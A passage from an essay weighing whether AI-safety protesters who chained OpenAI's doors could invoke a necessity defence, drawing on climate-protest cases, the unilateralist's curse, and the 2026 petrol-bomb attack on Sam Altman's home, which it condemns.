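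But the activists had no particular reason to think that 22 February was the last chance. If not knowing when the last chance would come were enough to justify a blockade, every day would count as an emergency until the race ended. Christiano's estimate for the coming year, which he gave 21 months after the blockade, makes the danger look closer. Even so, a 10% risk spread evenly over a year is about 0.03% a day, and closing every AI laboratory in the world for one day would mostly postpone that risk rather than remove it.

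It is even harder to show that the activists had no legal alternative. Besides protesting on the pavement, they could have petitioned, campaigned in elections or lobbied. ControlAI's American director, Connor Leahy, told Democracy Now! that most people he talks to in Congress hadn't heard about these dangers, and were often very worried once they had. Kaufmyn could reply that lawful warnings weren't adequate because years of them hadn't stopped anyone, and the 2023 letter did fail to produce a pause. But if a legal alternative had to succeed to count as adequate, everyone who lost a political argument could claim necessity.

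Campaigners could also sue. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI developing its product without safety measures approved by a third party. Two months later, four non-profits sued five companies to freeze the most advanced development, according to Nagle (2026), in *Just the Docs*. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt such suits can work before a disaster happens. These cases also came too late to count against Kaufmyn, who has to be judged on what she could have done in February 2025. Her own change of plan is more damaging to her case. After her conviction, she said Stop AI was turning to the legislators at City Hall because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies", and a prosecutor would say much the same.

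Finally, a reasonable person would have to believe both that the danger was real and that chaining the doors was necessary to prevent it. Russell's testimony and the 2023 extinction statement support the first belief but not the second. OpenAI's rivals were still working, and its own offices were due to reopen on Monday. Reichstadter said that the group's blockades had "gotten attention around the world". That attention might eventually help prevent extinction, but only if it persuaded somebody with more power than the protesters to act.

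### A message or a barricade

The philosopher John Rawls described civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change laws or government policies. People who practise it accept the legal consequences, which shows that they respect the law in general. Kaufmyn fits this description well. She told Gazetteer SF that she was "willing to accept the consequences" and mainly wanted to spread the message.

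If the blockade was a message, it was closer to warning people than to compelling them, and it burdened OpenAI only slightly. But the group also described it as an attempt to stop the company's work. That would be compulsion without authority, which only the necessity defence could excuse in law. So the more convincingly the activists present the blockade as speech, the harder it is to argue that it was necessary to prevent extinction.

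Someone can reasonably admire Kaufmyn's protest and still think the jury was right to convict her. In *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, Khan (2026), speaking for a human-rights group, condemned her imprisonment and urged authorities not to punish peaceful protesters disproportionately. That argument concerns her sentence and doesn't depend on a necessity defense, since a court could convict everyone who blocks a door without jailing peaceful first offenders.

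### Two climate cases

Climate activists have tried the same defence, with mixed results. Legal Newsline describes a Minnesota case in which protesters broke into pipeline facilities with bolt cutters and turned valves to stop the flow of Canadian crude oil. In October 2017, Judge Robert Tiffany ruled that four defendants could argue that they were trying to prevent "imminent climate catastrophe". No jury ever decided on that argument, because Tiffany acquitted them at trial a year later, before they had presented their defence. He did so because prosecutors hadn't proved that the defendants had damaged the pipeline.

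In Washington State in 2016, a judge let expert witnesses testify for activists who had blocked an oil train, but then refused to let the jury consider the necessity defense. The jury convicted the activists of trespassing. So we can't infer from Russell's testimony whether Kaufmyn's jury was allowed to consider that defense.

The Minnesota protesters had a stronger case than Stop AI in one respect. They physically interrupted the flow of oil, and every barrel left unburned prevents a little warming, whereas nobody knows how much, if at all, a chain on a closed office reduces the risk of an AI takeover. But if Kaufmyn was right about the timing, the danger she was protesting was both nearer and larger.

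Federal courts are stricter. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), protesters had obstructed a tax office in Arizona to protest against American policy in El Salvador. The appeals court ruled out the necessity defence whenever people break a law other than the one they are protesting against, partly because they can always petition Congress. Kaufmyn wasn't protesting against trespass law, so she would probably have lost under that rule. State courts don't have to follow it, so much depends on the individual judge. In *What Went Wrong in the Sonoma Trial*, a defendant in a Californian animal-rights case who had relied partly on necessity complains of losing defences that the activists had been allowed in earlier trials.

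### Twenty groups that are each usually right

Even if one group's reasons for drastic action look good, it isn't the only group deciding whether to act. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider an action that any one of several well-meaning people could take alone. If the action would do harm, most of them may see this and hold back, but the harm will still happen if one person misjudges it and acts.

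Suppose 20 groups are each considering a drastic act, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it justified. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake and acts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 50 groups, it is about 92%. To bring the chance down to 5% with 20 groups, each group would need an error rate of about 0.26%, roughly a twentieth of the original rate.

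AI campaigners read many of the same books, so their mistakes probably aren't independent. This makes it less likely that at least one group goes wrong, but more likely that several go wrong together. The calculation doesn't show that a lone group is always mistaken, but such a group should treat the restraint of the other nineteen as evidence against acting, and should have a good reason to think it knows something they don't.

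AI developers face the same problem. If 20 laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, at least one will probably release it. Campaigners can fairly use this argument against developers, but then they have to accept that it applies to them too.

This applies much less to warnings. If each of the 20 groups had a 5% chance of issuing a false alarm, the chance of at least one would again be 64%. But the other 19 could check the evidence and publish a reply, and the public could ignore the alarm. If a group kills someone, the others can object only after the person is dead. A peaceful blockade falls between the two but is closer to a warning, because police can cut the protesters' chains within hours.

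Some warnings have irreversible effects. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes that Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of superintelligence helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

### The attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, his backpack reportedly held a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives.

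Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports that his lawyers said he was having an acute mental health crisis and called the case "a property crime at best" because nobody was injured. He had not yet entered a plea, and the allegations were unproven.

The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Many people outside the movement disapproved less, and some joked about the attack or praised it online.

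The argument Stop AI used to defend its blockade can't justify the bombing, whoever threw the bomb. The bomb put the people in the house at risk of death. It also had almost no chance of preventing extinction, because OpenAI could replace its chief executive and its rivals would carry on. Even someone who is certain that superintelligence would kill everyone needs a reason to think that violence would help, and the problem of the 20 groups is a strong reason to distrust anyone who claims to have found one.

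Critics may still blame the warnings for making violence more likely. Transformer replies that decades of climate activism haven't led to comparable attacks on oil executives, and that political organising gives angry people an alternative to violence. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because few climate campaigners say that everyone could die within three years.

Campaigners can at least avoid encouraging violence and warn others when they see signs of it. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips circulated of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to "burn" the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the language. In November 2025, Stop AI publicly warned that a co-founder who had recently left the group might obtain a weapon to use against employees of AI companies. KQED reports that OpenAI had locked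 down its offices the day before because of threats that authorities attributed to him.

*From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between the movement's sense of urgency and its openness to drastic measures. People can be terrified of a danger and still think that breaking the law would make it worse, so the gap isn't necessarily hypocrisy. On 2 December 2026, 22-year-old Elliot Callender reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. His protest may do him lasting harm, but unlike a petrol bomb, it doesn't put anyone else's life at risk.
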